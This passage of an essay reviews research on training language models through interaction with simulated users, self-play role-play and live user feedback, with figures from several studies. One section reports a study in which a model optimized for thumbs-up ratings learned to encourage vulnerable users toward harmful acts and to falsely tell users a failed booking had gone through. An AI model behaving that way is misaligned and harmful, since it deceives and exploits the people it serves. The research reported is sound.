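| DPO on records | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| The same, then live DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

This is close to the comparison Schilbach's replay suggests, between taking part in exchanges and learning from records of them. Live training improved five of the six results, but the live versions also trained for longer, which may explain the improvement. With DPO, training on the records alone produced at least four-fifths of the total improvement on each task. A model can apparently learn much of this behaviour by reading if the records show an assistant like itself and someone has marked which replies turned out well, but ordinary writing has few such records.

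The tendency to ask questions also carried over to a new task. A version trained on coding answered questions about a passage, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model. But it also asked unnecessarily about 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. The gap between the two rates grew from about 7 to 25 percentage points, so the model had learned something about when to ask.

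### Whether the gains reach real people

In a study by Wu and colleagues, training a model with simulated users also made it better at helping real people, which success with simulated users doesn't guarantee. Each of the 201 participants wrote a document with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. The version trained with simulated users increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

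Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found that the benefit depends heavily on the simulated user. They trained copies of a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning, using the same rewards and judges and varying only the simulated user. The simplest simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a user. For another, they first fine-tuned that model on real people's messages to ChatGPT from the WildChat collection.

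Next, 283 people wrote with two assistants at once and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing program won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained original, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the program fitted to real users won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the role-player. Both were trained with the same rewards, so this last result is good evidence that the partner's behaviour affects what a model learns.

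Role-playing programs are too cooperative, and their messages are clearer and more complete than those of real users. One assistant was trained with the simplest role-playing program and another with the fitted program. When both talked to the simplest program, they scored 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100, respectively. When both talked to the fitted program, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. Researchers who test an assistant only with the program it trained with would miss most of this difference.

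Giving the role-player real opening messages and varied personalities helped but didn't close the gap. A larger role-player model made no significant difference, whereas a larger fitted model produced a better assistant. More capable models evidently don't simulate users more realistically unless they learn from real users.

On a set of real user requests, training with the fitted partner had its largest advantage over training with the role-player in creative writing, role-playing and editing, and no significant advantage in mathematics or coding. We would expect this pattern if practice with a partner mainly teaches a model how to deal with people. The advantage over an assistant trained with a more realistic role-player also grew as conversations with the fitted program got longer, as Ross and colleagues' argument about accumulating errors predicts.

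Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing program, but their assistant did better with real people. They used a larger model and a different reward, which included success at the task. Their participants also rated a whole conversation with one assistant, while Suh and colleagues' participants compared single replies side by side. A clarifying question may look worse in such a comparison, even to the person who has to answer it. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

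The assistant practised with the fitted program, which had learned from written records how users behave. This weakens the fourth premise, that text cannot make up for missing interaction. The records contained the information an assistant needs about real users, but predicting text may be a poor way to turn that information into good conduct. Practising with a partner built from the same kind of text may work better.

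### Role-play with a copy of itself

Users want help, but in much of social life both sides have aims of their own. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, trained a model on role-play in which two characters, such as people negotiating a deal, have private goals. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o plays both characters in a large number of conversations.
2. A language model reads each finished conversation and scores how much every remark helped the speaker's goal, the relationship and the exchange of information.
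3. A reward model learns to predict these scores from the conversation up to that point.
4. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters imitates GPT-4o's conversations, then talks to a copy of itself and learns from the reward model's scores.

This last step is self-play, in which a model practises against itself and so always has a partner. GPT-4o rated how well each character achieved its goal in the hardest scenarios, out of 10. The Qwen model scored 6.76 after imitation alone and 7.81 after self-play. With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model scored 7.17, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o itself. The improvement held with five different partners and five different AI judges, so the model had not simply learned to exploit its own habits.

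Human judges rated the improvement as smaller than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o rated the trained model 0.97 points higher than a model trained with an earlier method, while people rated it 0.48 points higher. Rewarding the model for its effect on relationships and for exchanging information, as well as for reaching its goal, added 0.60 points to GPT-4o's rating but only 0.09 to the human rating. The judges rated conversations between programs, so the study does not show that people would enjoy dealing with the trained model.

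In the most informative comparison, which concerns the second step, the scoring model was given only the conversation up to each remark, not how it ended. The trained model then scored 6.69, slightly worse than with imitation alone, so the improvement depended on information about what happened after each remark. This supports the idea that learners need to know the consequences of what people say, though not necessarily of their own remarks, because the scores came from finished conversations between other speakers. During self-play, the model received a score for each remark immediately, regardless of what its partner said next.

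### Learning from live users

Companies can also train models on ratings from their own users, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that it withdrew. In principle, this is much closer to a child's exchange than standard preference training is, because the feedback comes from the person the model is dealing with. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how it can go wrong. The experiments used simulated users because exposing real people to such a model would be unethical.

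In one experiment, a version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training talked to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or down. After each round of conversations, it trained on those ratings. Some users discussed a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and liked being encouraged to act on it. Within a few rounds, the model had learned to encourage them.

The model learned this even when only 2% of the users rewarded such replies. It identified these users from descriptions of their character, encouraged them, and kept giving everyone else sensible advice. In a sense, this is impressive functional theory of mind, because the model adapted its behaviour to what each person would respond to. It could count as a success in a test of whether interaction improves social skill.

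In another setting, the model tried to book a flight for a user and the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model began trying to talk users out of the trip. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data in some runs, did not help much. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little or not at all.

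Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the study can't show how often real users would do so. It does show that a small minority of such users could be enough for a model to learn that behaviour. It also points to an advantage of standard preference training, in which an outside rater usually gives the model no clues about who they are. The model can still learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't learn to pick out the most vulnerable. Raters who chat with the model lose some of this protection.

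Interaction makes a model better for people only if the training signal includes what happens to them later. As with ratings of ChatGPT, users give a thumbs-up before they see the consequences, and the person whose booking doesn't exist finds out only at the airport. Wu and colleagues' reward would catch some of these cases because it accounts for the next few turns of the conversation, but it would miss harm that takes weeks to appear. In contrast, a parent who gives in to a child's every demand will usually still be there when the trouble starts, and so has a reason to change.

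### Whether the timing matters

The deprivation argument also suggests that interaction might have to come early. A critical period is a stricter version of the sensitive period in children, after which the missing experience no longer helps. A child's brain matures with age regardless of experience, so it may become less able to learn from late experience. A model's parameters change only through training, and developers decide how strongly each new example changes them. A model would therefore have a critical period only if earlier training made later learning harder.

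The experiments with large models are evidence against a strict critical period, after which models could no longer learn the behaviours measured. Wu, Suh and Yu and their colleagues all added practice after pretraining and other post-training, and their models still learned to ask more questions, write more helpfully with users or achieve more in role-play.

But a learner that can pick something up late may still learn it less well than one that started early. Liu and colleagues' results give a small hint about this. After 100,000 words of pretraining, the rewards had erratic effects, and many of the words the models produced were not real. The effects became consistent from a million words onwards. A learner apparently needs some exposure before feedback is useful, because a caregiver can't respond helpfully to nonsense. The two most effective rewards helped somewhat less after 10 million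 words than after one million. This could mean that feedback works less well on a more settled learner, or that the better-trained models had fewer mistakes left to correct.

Developers can also mix the two kinds of learning early in training. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* describes a study by Ma and colleagues in which a small model alternated between predicting text and making its own attempts, which were compared with those of a more advanced "teacher" model. The small model learned words better than one that only predicted text. This suggests that early feedback helps, but doesn't show that it helps more than the same feedback given at the end of training.

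To test whether the timing of interaction matters, researchers would need to train several copies of a model on the same text and the same number of exchanges, placing the exchanges at the beginning, middle or end of training. Copies that interacted early would need a refresher at the end, since later text might overwrite what they had learned. If they still dealt with new partners better than copies that interacted only at the end, timing would matter. If the late copies did just as well, developers could keep leaving interaction until after pretraining and concentrate on finding better partners.
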